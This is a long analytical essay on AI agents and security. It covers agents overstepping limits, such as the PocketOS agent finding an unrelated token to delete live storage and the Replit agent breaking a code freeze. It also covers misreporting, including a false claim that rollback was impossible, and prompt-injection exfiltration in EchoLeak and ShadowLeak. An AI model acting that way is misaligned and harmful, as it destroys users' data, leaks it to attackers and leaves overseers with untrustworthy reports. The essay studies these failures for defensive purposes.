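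Ibrahim and Li contrast this with OAuth tokens, whose contents stay fixed once a server has issued them. If a coding agent passes a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, an OAuth system needs several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li's scheme can also limit how many more times an agent's authority can be handed on, and a limit of zero prevents the agent from passing it on at all.

Attenuation requires a way to tell which of two permissions is narrower. Reading one folder is clearly narrower than reading the whole drive, but "edit proposals" and "read budgets" have no natural order. Ibrahim and Li leave such rankings to each organisation. The rule also sets no limit on the original grant. Giving an agent all of an engineer's permissions satisfies the rule, because the agent has no more than the engineer, even if the task needed only a tenth of them.

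### Least autonomy

A group of agents may be able to do something the organisation never meant to allow, even when each agent's permissions look reasonable. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) therefore argues that least privilege alone isn't enough. An agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve another agent's access, or get things done by influencing agents that have permissions it lacks. Parisel proposes a complementary rule called *least autonomy*, in which "autonomy" means how much authority an agent can reach, including through other agents, not how long it works without a person.

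An agent's *effective autonomy* is the set of its own permitted actions plus those of every agent it can influence, directly or through intermediaries. The model assumes one agent can influence another if the first can write to something the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It includes only links between agents whose permissions differ enough to matter.

To measure how far apart two permissions are, Parisel draws the organisation as a tree, with divisions branching into departments and then into individual resources. The distance between two resources is

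d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

where D is the depth of the lowest branch containing both, and F is a sensitivity score between 1 and 2. In an invented company, Finance and Engineering share a branch at depth 1, so two sensitive resources with a score of 1.75 are 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 apart. Resources in the Operations and Corporate divisions share only the root of the tree, at depth 0. With the same score, they are 1.75 × 1/2 = 0.875 apart.

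A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions:

- **Limited span.** No two actions within one agent's effective autonomy are further apart than a set budget, which is 0.5 in the example.
- **Authorised influence.** Someone has explicitly permitted every link through which one agent can influence another.
- **No dangerous combinations.** No agent can influence the agent that approves its access, or influence an agent whose access it approves. No agent's influence brings together areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

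One agent in the example writes audit evidence in Operations and reads legal files in Corporate. It has no links to other agents but still exceeds the budget (0.875 against a limit of 0.5).

In another pair of agents, one requests access to a restricted release and writes supporting evidence to a queue. The other reads the evidence and writes a decision to a second queue, which controls the access. The pair would pass a simple check for separation of duties because the requester and the approver are different agents. But the approver bases its decision on material from the requester, and text in that material could steer an approver that runs on a language model. Parisel's model flags the pair because the gap between their permissions reaches the threshold of 0.21875.

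A defender of least privilege could reply that the power to approve access is itself a permission, which the rule already tells organisations to restrict. People, like agents, write the evidence for their own requests, for example when they file expense claims. Parisel accepts much of this history, and cites earlier research on whether someone could acquire a forbidden right through a series of permitted steps. These objections don't refute the more modest point that a review of permissions one account at a time will miss the paths between accounts. Companies create those paths whenever they connect agents to each other.

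The model's practical value is less certain. A link means influence is possible, and the model treats every message channel as two-way, so a company whose agents all talk to each other might get a very long list of warnings. Security staff also have to choose the threshold, the budget and the areas to keep apart. Parisel reasonably presents the method as a way to find arrangements that deserve a closer look.

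### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, a tool that Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to examine their cloud costs went down for 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to change the system, according to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* (2026). Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

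Employees said that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools the same permissions as that person. Engineers normally needed a second person's approval for such changes. Wang and colleagues write that Kiro "bypassed" this two-person sign-off, which could suggest that the agent defeated a working control. But according to the employees, the people involved let the change go ahead without requiring a second person's approval.

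Amazon disputed the newspaper's account in a public statement, blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, AWS Cost Explorer, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about it. It argued that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. Amazon had told the Financial Times that, by default, Kiro asks for authorisation before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected".

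The two sides also disagreed about an earlier outage, which employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon told the newspaper that the incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its later statement, it called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

The employees' and Amazon's accounts of the December outage differ less than they seem to. Both describe permissions that were too broad, and Amazon gives no other explanation in its statement of what deleted the environment. Amazon is right that tighter access would have prevented the deletion whether a person or an agent attempted it. But the broad access only made the deletion possible. According to the employees, Kiro chose to delete a live environment to make a change, and an engineer with the same access might have chosen something else.

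Amazon cannot establish that the AI made no difference without knowing how often engineers make the same choice in similar circumstances. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in the answer. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and some staff were unhappy about pressure to use the tools. Outsiders cannot check either account against the company's internal review.

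A few months later, Fortune (2026) reported that an internal Amazon document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and again blamed a user error that its systems had allowed to spread too far.

The December case shows how a permission can lose its safeguards when an agent receives it from an engineer. An engineer's broad access is less dangerous if a colleague has to approve their changes, but Kiro received the access without that requirement. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. In December 2026, AWS also previewed a way to give each agent its own identity, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight*. An administrator could then give an agent fewer permissions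 than the engineer who uses it.

### Who answers for an agent's actions

Companies have always delegated work to people whose thinking they cannot inspect, so it isn't obvious why delegating to software should be more troubling. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, takes up this objection and answers it with four premises:

1. Responsibility attaches to people by default. An employer can question or punish a colleague who signs off a change, and a court can call them to testify. Contracts, professional licences and liability law all support this. An agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has arranged for someone to be.
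2. Meetings, audits and sign-offs developed to suit the pace of human work. Agents can produce more than these processes can absorb.
3. Anyone who can influence what an agent reads may be able to steer it. Manipulating an employee takes social engineering, which organisations already train their staff to resist.
4. People show when they are unsure, by hedging, asking for help or saying that they don't know. AI systems sound almost equally fluent whether or not they are right.

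Dykstra concludes that organisations have to build the kind of accountability for software that they already have for employees. The fourth premise, that an AI's expressions of confidence are only weakly related to its reliability, looks the weakest on the evidence so far. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, and the Opus 5 agent reported the damage it had done. However, these examples don't refute the premise.

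The first premise combines accountability and deterrence. Accountability means that someone has to explain an action and bear the consequences, and deterrence means that the prospect of those consequences influences the choice beforehand. An employee with access to the payment system is subject to both, because they may lose their job or go to prison for misusing it.

A script can't be held to account, but the programmer who chose its actions can. If GitHub's managers wanted to know why the test routine destroyed databases, they could ask whoever wrote it. When an agent runs a command, there may be nobody who chose that particular command. A developer can retrain the agent or withdraw it from use, which may prevent a repetition, but the agent has no salary or licence to lose. The people who gave it the task and the access can still be held to account for those decisions.

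Insider crime tests this argument. A payments clerk who sends money to an invented supplier has valid permission, knows the penalty and does it anyway. Dykstra concedes that insider threats are an old problem and does not claim that delegating to people is safe. Such crimes show that punishment fails to deter some people, but not how many others it deters, because a fraud that someone decided against leaves no record. Companies have never relied on punishment alone, which is partly why they often bar the person who adds a supplier from paying it.

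Deterrence is less likely to prevent accidents. The engineer at Resend did not know that the command would delete the company's data, so they did not weigh the consequences of deleting it. The threat of punishment might make people more careful, but it can also give them a reason to hide a mistake. For accidents, then, an employee's advantage over an agent comes more from being able to explain afterwards what they thought they were doing than from having something to lose.

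Another reply to Dykstra is that the organisation that deploys an agent remains liable for the agent's actions. If the inbox agent pays a fraudster, the company loses its own money and still owes the real supplier. Amazon could not simply blame Kiro for the outage, and it responded with peer review and staff training. An agent's actions therefore have consequences for the company that deploys it, which gives the company a strong reason to restrict the agent.

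The reply is correct, but a company is generally liable for its employees' work too. When the clerk made the payment, the company was liable and the clerk was also personally responsible. Replacing the clerk with an agent removes that personal responsibility and leaves only the company's liability. To restore something like it, the company could name a person responsible for each agent and give that person the power to restrict or stop it, since without that power the responsibility would be nominal.

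Liability also depends on records. *Authorization Architectures* describes "shadow agents", which staff set up without registering them, using shared keys or their own logins. When one sends a request to a payment system, the request may carry only a generic key, so investigators cannot tell which agent acted or for whom. The problem grows when a chain of agents crosses several companies, because each company may hold only part of the record. The review lists as unresolved whose evidence should decide who was responsible.

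## Mistakes without an attacker

An operator with valid permission and no bad intentions can still delete the wrong thing, usually because someone has a fact wrong. Four accidents show how this happens with each kind of operator.

An engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, wiped the wrong server (GitLab, *Postmortem of database outage of January 31*, 2017). At Atlassian, which makes software for planning and tracking work, an outage began when a script deleted hundreds of customers' sites (Atlassian, 2022). The other two accidents involved coding agents. SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, lost a live database while its founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an application on the Replit platform. At Crane's company, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, an agent deleted the live data (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed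 in Writing*).

| | GitLab, January 2017 | Atlassian, April 2022 | Replit's customer, July 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An engineer | A script | An AI agent | An AI agent |
| Decision | Empty a standby server | Delete an obsolete app from customers' sites | Send a change to the database during a freeze | Delete a storage volume to fix a login problem |
| False assumption | This is the standby server | The list identifies apps | The database is empty, so the change is safe | The deletion will affect only the test environment |
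| Permission used | An engineer's access to the live server | An interface that could delete apps or whole sites | Direct access to a database shared by testing and live use | A token covering the whole hosting account |
| Who noticed | The engineer, after a second or two | A customer, after eight minutes | Lemkin, after the deletion | Crane, who alerted the host within ten minutes |
| Lost for good | About six hours of changes, including some 5,000 projects and 700 user accounts | At most five minutes of data per customer | Apparently nothing, though records of 1,206 executives disappeared for a time | Nothing, according to the host |
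| Recovery | About 18 hours | 3 to 14 days | A built-in rollback; SaaStr gives no duration | More than 30 hours |

### The wrong server at GitLab

GitLab ran its live database on a primary server and kept a copy on a secondary server, ready to take over. On 31 January 2017, a surge in load broke the copying between them. To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the secondary's data directory and copy everything across again. They emptied the directory, but the copying tool then appeared to hang.

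An engineer suspected that earlier attempts had left files in the way and tried to empty the directory a second time, but the command ran on the primary server instead. The two servers' names began with "db1" and "db2" and were otherwise identical. When the engineer stopped the command, about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice of the incident.

The suspicion about leftover files was also wrong, so emptying the right server would probably have achieved nothing. The tool normally waits silently until the primary starts sending data. A colleague knew this but was not around that evening, and neither GitLab's instructions nor the tool's official documentation made it clear.

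GitLab then found that it had no usable daily backup. The backup job used an older version of the database software than the live database, so it stopped with an error. The job emailed warnings, but the receiving server rejected them because they failed an authentication check. Nobody was responsible for testing the backups. By luck, an engineer had copied the live database for an unrelated test about six hours before the deletion, and GitLab restored that copy from slow disks.

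InfoQ's *Fatigue, Spam, and Lack of Backups Take down GitLab.com* (2017) lists the engineer's tiredness among the causes of the outage. In its own analysis, GitLab pointed to a manual, poorly documented procedure. The company decided to display each server's name more clearly and to improve recovery. It chose not to block dangerous commands, because blocking one would leave many other ways to lose data.

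### The wrong list at Atlassian

Atlassian had built the functions of an add-on called Insight into one of its main products, and wanted to delete the old add-on from customers' sites. A site holds all the Atlassian products a customer uses. The team that requested the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the add-on. The deletion interface accepted either kind and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without a warning.

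Three checks failed to catch the error:

- **Peer review.** Colleagues examined which interface the script called and how, but not what the identifiers stood for.
- **Testing.** Engineers ran the script in a test environment, where the customers' identifiers did not exist.
- **A small first run.** The script correctly removed the add-on from 30 live sites, because staff had compiled that list before the misunderstanding.

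The next run used the wrong list and deleted 883 sites, belonging to 775 customers, in 23 minutes. The first customer complaint arrived 15 minutes before the script finished. Atlassian's monitoring raised no alarm because the deletions followed a standard workflow, and staff took 67 minutes to connect the complaint with the script. The deletions also removed some customers' contact details, so those customers could not file support tickets in the usual way.

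The script had two modes: marking data for deletion, and erasing it permanently to meet legal requirements. Atlassian said in a statement quoted by TechRadar that staff had used both the wrong mode and the wrong list. Backups existed, but the company had prepared to restore only one site at a time. Its first method took about 70 steps and gave each restored site new identifiers, so the company had to correct every record that contained the old ones.

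### The freeze at Replit's customer

Lemkin had spent more than 100 hours over nine days "vibe coding", describing an application in conversation and letting an agent build it. He had declared a freeze on changes. According to SaaStr, he gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing the code and then ran a command that destroyed the live data. Analytics India Magazine, working from Lemkin's screenshots, reported that the agent had found what looked like an empty database and treated sending its changes there as safe.

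Lemkin himself had wrongly assumed that the preview version of his application had a separate database, but Replit used the same one for testing and live data. The agent needed no extra access to reach his customers' records, because it was already working in the database that held them.

The agent then told Lemkin he could not recover the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. Replit has since separated the two databases, and its *Data recovery* page describes how to restore the live one to an earlier point in time.

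### The stray token at PocketOS

On 24 April 2026, the commercial coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a private copy for testing. It found a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. It looked for a credential that would allow this, found one in a file unrelated to the job, and sent a single request. The volume held the live database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

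Published accounts disagree about what kind of credential it was. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, says it was a key for Amazon's cloud service. Crane says it was a Railway token he had created to add and remove web domains. Railway's statement, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also describes a Railway token on the customer's machine. Crane and Railway were both directly involved, and Crane publicly blamed Railway for much of what happened, so their agreement on this point is convincing.

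Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Crane could have created a token with less access. Crane says that every Railway token had full power over the account. Abdelwahab says that this one had the broadest access available and that narrower kinds existed, including tokens for one project or one environment, but he concedes that the process for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right, because Abdelwahab doesn't mention a token that could only manage domains, and even a token limited to PocketOS's live project might have been able to delete its data.

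Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the interface the agent used deleted volumes immediately. It also made the backups appear to be gone. Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars. Railway later recovered everything, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and extended the 48-hour delay to the interface the agent had used.

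Similar accidents have continued. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that an agent running in Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered another case, in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished television season.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and defects

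The psychologists Donald Norman and James Reason developed the usual classification of human error. It compares what a person meant to do with what they did:

- A *slip* is a correct intention carried out wrongly, such as pressing the wrong button.
- A *lapse* is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to log out of a live server.
- A *mistake* is an action that goes as planned when the plan itself is wrong.

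Reason treated deliberate rule-breaking separately, as a *violation*, even when the person means well.

GitLab's engineer made a mistake in believing that leftover files were blocking the copy, and then a slip in emptying the primary server instead of the secondary. Norman attributed this kind of slip to the similarity between the right object and the wrong one. If the engineer had forgotten which server a window was connected to, that was also a lapse. Each kind of error needs its own remedy. A clearer server name helps prevent the slip but would not have corrected the mistaken diagnosis, which needed better documentation or help from the absent colleague.

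A *software defect* is a fault in a program's code, design or configuration. It produces the same wrong result whenever the same conditions recur. GitLab's backup job, for example, would have failed every night until someone changed the version. Repetition makes a defect dangerous, but also easier to find and fix permanently.

The Atlassian case is less clear-cut. The script ran correctly on a bad list, so the original error was a person's. But Atlassian also blamed the interface, which treated a request to delete an entire site like a request to delete an add-on. Because of that design defect, any similar mix-up would have caused the same damage.

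AI agents' errors fall into at least three groups:

- **Misreading a request.** The agent that bought eggs for a journalist had only been asked to find cheap ones.
- **Guessing wrongly about its surroundings.** The PocketOS agent apparently took live storage for test storage, and the Opus 5 agent gave Prisma the address of a live database where it needed a disposable one.
- **Disregarding a written instruction.** The agent on Replit had the instruction to make no changes and made them anyway.

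Tests that check only the finished work can miss that an agent misread the request. Mittal and colleagues note that an agent may complete a job in a way its user neither intended nor expected. For example, an agent asked to fix a login error may fix it but lose a database in the process.

### Are the agents' errors new?

The agents' accidents closely resemble older ones caused by people. People were confusing test systems with live ones long before agents arrived, as happened at Resend and GitHub. They also use passwords they happen to find, and ignore rules that get in the way of finishing a job. Some engineers even break a freeze by making one change on a Friday evening that they think is harmless.

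The companies also made similar repairs. Atlassian adopted delayed deletion after an accident with a script, and Railway did the same after an accident with an agent. By November 2022, Atlassian had also reduced the number of services that could delete data. Replit separated test data from live data, which would have protected Lemkin's records from a careless employee as well. If the same precautions prevent these losses whether a person, a script or an agent makes the mistake, a company gains little from treating agents' errors as a separate type.

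The argument for a new type of failure is based on how the agents came to act. The engineer at GitLab was carrying out an established repair step, emptying a server, but chose the wrong server. At PocketOS, nobody had asked for a deletion. The agent decided to delete storage to fix a login problem, then searched for a credential that would let it do so. An engineer might do the same, but most would see that deleting storage was a much bigger step than the job required.

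The Replit case is also hard to fit into the human categories. A person who ignores eleven warnings in capital letters has usually forgotten them, misunderstood them or decided to disregard them. The agent had the warnings in writing and could repeat them afterwards, so forgetting is an unlikely explanation, although a long session can push early text out of a model's context. There is also no good evidence that it decided to disregard them. A model can produce both an accurate statement of a rule and a command that breaks it, because nothing forces the two outputs to agree.

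Abdelwahab adds that a person knows what "production" means even when a system treats production and staging alike. He also says that a person who makes a mistake tends to stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to carry on. The first point fits the PocketOS case. The second is weaker, because the Opus 5 agent stopped and reported the damage, and Resend's staff made a second mistake when they chose the wrong backup. Railway was also explaining its own part in an accident, so it had a reason to emphasise what was unusual about the agent.

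Mistakes by AI agents lead to familiar kinds of loss, though some of the causes are new. The categories used for human error depend on knowing what someone intended, but investigators can only infer an agent's intention from the text and commands it leaves. This matters most for remedies aimed at the person. Rest may help a tired engineer but does nothing for a model, and retraining one employee is unlike retraining a model that thousands of customers use. Remedies aimed at the system, such as separate databases and recoverable deletions, apply to agents with little change.

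Neither these cases nor the 695-incident study by Wang and colleagues shows whether agents make such errors more or less often than people do.

### Why an instruction is weaker than a missing permission

An instruction to an agent is part of the text that its model reads. It makes some actions more or less likely, but so does everything else in that text, including error messages and the original request. The software that runs the model's commands does not usually check them against the instruction. The database checks only whether the credential allows the operation. Crane writes that system prompts, the standing instructions that developers give a model, are "advisory, not enforcing".

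Even a very obedient model leaves some risk when it acts often. Suppose that an agent breaks a ban on deletions in one action out of every 10,000, and that each action is independent of the others. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one forbidden deletion is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.095

or nearly 10%. The numbers are invented, but they show why a rule that works in every short trial may still fail in long use. If the agent's credential cannot delete anything, the database refuses the thousandth attempt just as it refused the first.

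Whoever writes an agent's instructions also has to anticipate the danger and put it into words. Crane says the PocketOS agent broke every safety rule it had, but the rule it quoted back to him banned destructive *git* commands unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, and the agent deleted the volume through Railway's interface. A sensible colleague would have understood that the rule's purpose covered this deletion too, but a limit on permissions works whether or not the agent understands its purpose.

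Removing a permission has to include removing the other ways to get it. Nobody gave the PocketOS agent the Railway token for its job, but the agent could read the file that contained the token, which in practice gave it the token's powers. An administrator who reviewed only the credentials assigned to the agent might have concluded that it could not touch live storage. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin, for the same reason, later advised users to be completely sure which data an agent can touch.

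An agent that maintains a database may need permission to delete tables, but ordinary permissions can't restrict it to tables that are really obsolete. Instructions are still useful for that kind of judgement. But the platform should enforce a rule with no exceptions, such as a freeze, if it can. SaaStr says that Replit's platform couldn't enforce a freeze, so Lemkin had only his warnings to rely on.

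### Why an agent's explanation is poor evidence

Crane asked the PocketOS agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated all its principles. Crane called this a confession and presented it as evidence of the cause. According to Fortune (2025), the Replit agent also admitted fault when questioned, saying it had panicked at the empty results and ignored an instruction to wait for approval.

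A model asked why it deleted something answers as it answers any other question, by producing text that fits its context. By then the context may contain the rules, the command, the damage and the user's angry messages. An apology that lists the broken rules is a likely continuation, whatever led to the command. The model has no stored record of the calculation that selected the deletion, so it cannot look up the reason and might give a different one if asked again.

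The wording of a question can also shape the answer. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* says that the Replit agent admitted its "catastrophic error in judgment" when pushed. A person might say they "panicked" at such a moment, and the model learned from text that people wrote, so its use of the word is not evidence that anything like panic occurred. SaaStr nevertheless repeated the word, in quotation marks, in its explanation of the accident.

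Lemkin's agent made one claim that was easy to check, which was that no rollback was possible. Vanlightly, an engineer who writes about recovering from agents' errors, notes that Lemkin got his data back by going against that advice. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent. If the agent was wrong about a documented feature of the product it was running on, its account of its own reasons deserves no more trust than its claim about rollback.

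The assumptions attributed to the two agents come largely from the agents' own later statements. The PocketOS agent may have guessed that the volume belonged to staging, as it said, or the difference between staging and production may have played no part in its choice. There was more to check in the other two cases. At GitLab, the engineer's false belief fits events that colleagues witnessed, and at Atlassian, investigators could compare the list of identifiers with the one the team should have supplied.

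People also give unreliable explanations, especially when their jobs are at stake. But an engineer can remember what was on the screen and what they were trying to do, and investigators can compare that account with what colleagues saw. The agent's answer is still useful for deciding what to check. If the agent says it never read the documentation, for instance, investigators can confirm that in the log of its actions.

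Logs record which text the model received, which commands it produced and which credential it used. If the developer has kept the full context, engineers can also put the agent back in the same situation, in a disposable copy of the system, and run it many times, which is impossible with a person. They can remove the login error, reword the rule or label the volume "production", and count how often the agent still deletes it.

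## Deceiving the operator

At GitLab and Atlassian, someone had a fact wrong by accident, but an attacker can deliberately give false information to an operator with valid permission so that the operator does the damage.

*Social engineering* means deceiving people, for example by telling an employee a false story so that they pay an invoice or give away a password. Its most common form is phishing, in which a message imitates a trusted sender. A program can't be persuaded, so in *software injection* an attacker exploits a defect that makes it run part of its input as a command. Against an AI agent, the attacker can use *prompt injection*, placing text where the agent will read it and treat it as an instruction.

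### The Arup video call

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received an email that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK. It invited him to a group video conference about confidential transactions. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator, describes the case without naming the firm. It says that fraudsters had made the conference in advance from public video clips and recordings of the officer's voice, so the employee never interacted with anyone on the call. The fraudsters ended the call on a pretext and sent their payment instructions by instant message.

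According to Fortune (2024), the employee was suspicious at first but put his doubts aside and made 15 transfers worth about HK$200 million ($25.6 million). Computing's *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m* reported that the fraud was discovered only after contact with headquarters.

The attackers needed public footage of an executive, the address of someone who could make payments, and a story that explained the secrecy. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, said in the World Economic Forum's *‘This happens more frequently than people realize’* (2025) that none of the company's systems were compromised, and called the crime "technology-enhanced social engineering". He later made a live deepfake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software, though it wasn't very convincing.

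The fake conference deceived one company. Fraudsters can reuse the idea, and in May 2024 someone posing as a finance chief on another video call persuaded an employee of a trading company in Hong Kong to send nearly HK$4 million. But they have to imitate a different executive and persuade a different employee for each new target.

No software patch can stop this kind of fraud. Hong Kong's police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test them with questions, and to confirm any request for money by phone. Questions would probably have exposed the Arup call, because a recording can't answer them. Questions and head movements will catch fewer fakes as live imitation improves, but calling headquarters on a known number will work however good the video looks.

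### The MOVEit breaches

In 2023, the criminal group Cl0p stole data from many organisations that used MOVEit Transfer, a Progress Software product for exchanging files. The group used SQL injection, exploiting a defect that let text from outside become part of MOVEit's commands to its database, which are written in the language SQL. MOVEit was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because the attackers used its access to read data they could not read themselves.

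The attackers needed an unpatched defect and servers they could reach over the internet. They did not have to persuade an employee of anything, and an input that worked against one unpatched server would generally work against others. The security company Emsisoft counted 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people, according to Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024).

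Progress released patches for three critical flaws between 31 May and 15 June 2023. A patch fixes the flaw on every server that receives it, but it doesn't bring back stolen files, and customers don't always install patches quickly. In Verizon's data, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited. The median time to a full repair was 43 days.

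### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security worked out how to make it leak internal data with a single email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack. The email looked like ordinary business correspondence but contained instructions. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with internal documents. It then followed the instructions, and its answer caused the recipient's software to send some of the internal data to the attacker's server.

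Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee didn't have to open a link or approve anything. The employee only had to use Copilot as part of their normal work. The email also contained instructions not to mention it, so Copilot's answer gave no hint that the email was involved.

An attacker needed little more than the email address of someone whose employer used Copilot. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its servers in May 2025. Customers had nothing to install, and Microsoft knew of no attacks on them.

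EchoLeak therefore shows what an attacker could have done, but it caused no known harm. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to extract data from an AI product in commercial use, but "weaponized" is too strong for a flaw that only researchers are known to have used. It also wasn't the first flaw of its kind in Copilot. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an injection flaw that researchers found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. There too, an email made Copilot collect sensitive information from the inbox, but the user had to click a link before the information was sent out.

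More than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024, so the same email might have worked against many of them. How much it obtained would have depended on each business's settings and data.

Copilot was also a fairly limited agent, because it could not send email by itself. ChatGPT's Deep Research, which browses the web for a user, had a related flaw called ShadowLeak. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, hidden instructions in an email could make Deep Research search a connected Gmail account and send the results to an attacker by visiting a web address that contained them. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. Again, there was no known campaign against real users.

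| | Arup, 2024 | MOVEit, 2023 | EchoLeak, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | An employee | A file-transfer program | An AI assistant |
| What the attacker needed | Footage of an executive and a plausible story | An unrepaired defect and a reachable server | The address of a Copilot user |
| What the operator did | Made 15 transfers | Ran outside text as part of a database command | Put internal data into an answer that leaked it |
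| Known victims | One company | 2,769 organisations and almost 95 million people | None |
| Repair | Better payment checks | A patch on each server | One fix on Microsoft's servers |
| Could the same kind of attack recur? | Yes | Not where queries keep data apart from commands | Yes, by another route |

### Why SQL injection has a complete fix

Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up their orders by name. A careless programmer writes code that inserts whatever the customer types into an SQL command and sends it to the database. This works for an ordinary name. But if a visitor types SQL instead, the database receives a single command, with nothing to mark which part the programmer wrote.

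A *parameterised query* keeps the two parts separate. The program first sends the database a command with an empty slot, such as "find the orders whose customer name equals [slot]". The database works out the command's structure before the program supplies the name, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a name to look up in its records. If the visitor typed an SQL command, the database doesn't run it and finds no matching customer.

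A parameterised query treats all input the same way, so it doesn't need to recognise an attack. Programmers can also try to filter out dangerous characters, but they then have to anticipate what an attacker will write. Industrial Cyber's *CISA, FBI release secure by design alert* reported a warning from the US cyber security agency CISA and the FBI that such filtering is brittle, hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass.

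The fix protects only the queries where programmers apply it, so one overlooked query can expose the database. A slot can hold a value, such as a customer's name, but usually not a table name. If users may choose a table, the program has to check their choice against a fixed list.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C says that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites. The MOVEit attacks show how much damage a rare defect can still do. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert*, which followed them, says that manufacturers still ship products with the defect after two decades of warnings. Guidance on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center asks manufacturers to enforce parameterised queries consistently, or to use tools that generate them automatically,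 so that safety doesn't depend on each programmer remembering to use them.

### Why a language model has no equivalent

A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens (short fragments of text), then predicts the next token. David C points out that nothing in this process enforces a boundary between instructions and data.

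In his example, a recruiter asks a model whether a CV meets the requirements for a job, and the candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the whole CV as data, but the model processes both the hidden sentence and the list of qualifications as text that may affect its prediction.

Developers can make this attack harder by training a model to give priority to its developer's instructions, putting labels around outside text, or running a separate classifier that looks for injected commands. Reddy and Gujral recommend such labels for emails from external senders. But a label only influences the model, like Lemkin's written warnings to the Replit agent. It doesn't block injected commands the way a parameterised query does in a database, or the way a missing permission blocks an action.

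Classifiers have the same weakness as SQL filters. An attacker can phrase a request in countless ways, so a list of forbidden phrases will always be incomplete. The EchoLeak email got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions by reading like a normal request to a human recipient.

One obstacle to inventing a parameterised query for language models is that people often want the data to influence what the agent does. A database can compare a name with its records without interpreting it, but an agent has to interpret an email to summarise it. If a user says "do whatever the client asks for in this message", part of the message is an instruction. A rule that no outside text may affect the agent's actions would prevent the attack, but it would also prevent much of the agent's useful work.

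A developer can restore part of the separation outside the model. For a routine task, ordinary software might set the list of actions before the agent reads any outside text, and use the text only to fill in details such as a date or a total. This is close to a parameterised query. It works less well when the agent has to read the text to find out what to do next, and an attacker may still falsify the details. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. That conclusion is about current language models and might not hold for a different design.

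### How often people fall for it

People can't be patched as software can, so the usual remedy is training. The best evidence on whether it works comes from a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses the results. Over eight months in 2023, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails drawn from ten different messages.

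The hospital randomly assigned employees to one of five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in a simulated email immediately saw a training page. The pages were either static or interactive, and gave either general advice or advice about the email the person had just fallen for. People in the fifth group saw only an error page. Without this control group, a fall in clicks could simply mean that the later emails were less convincing.

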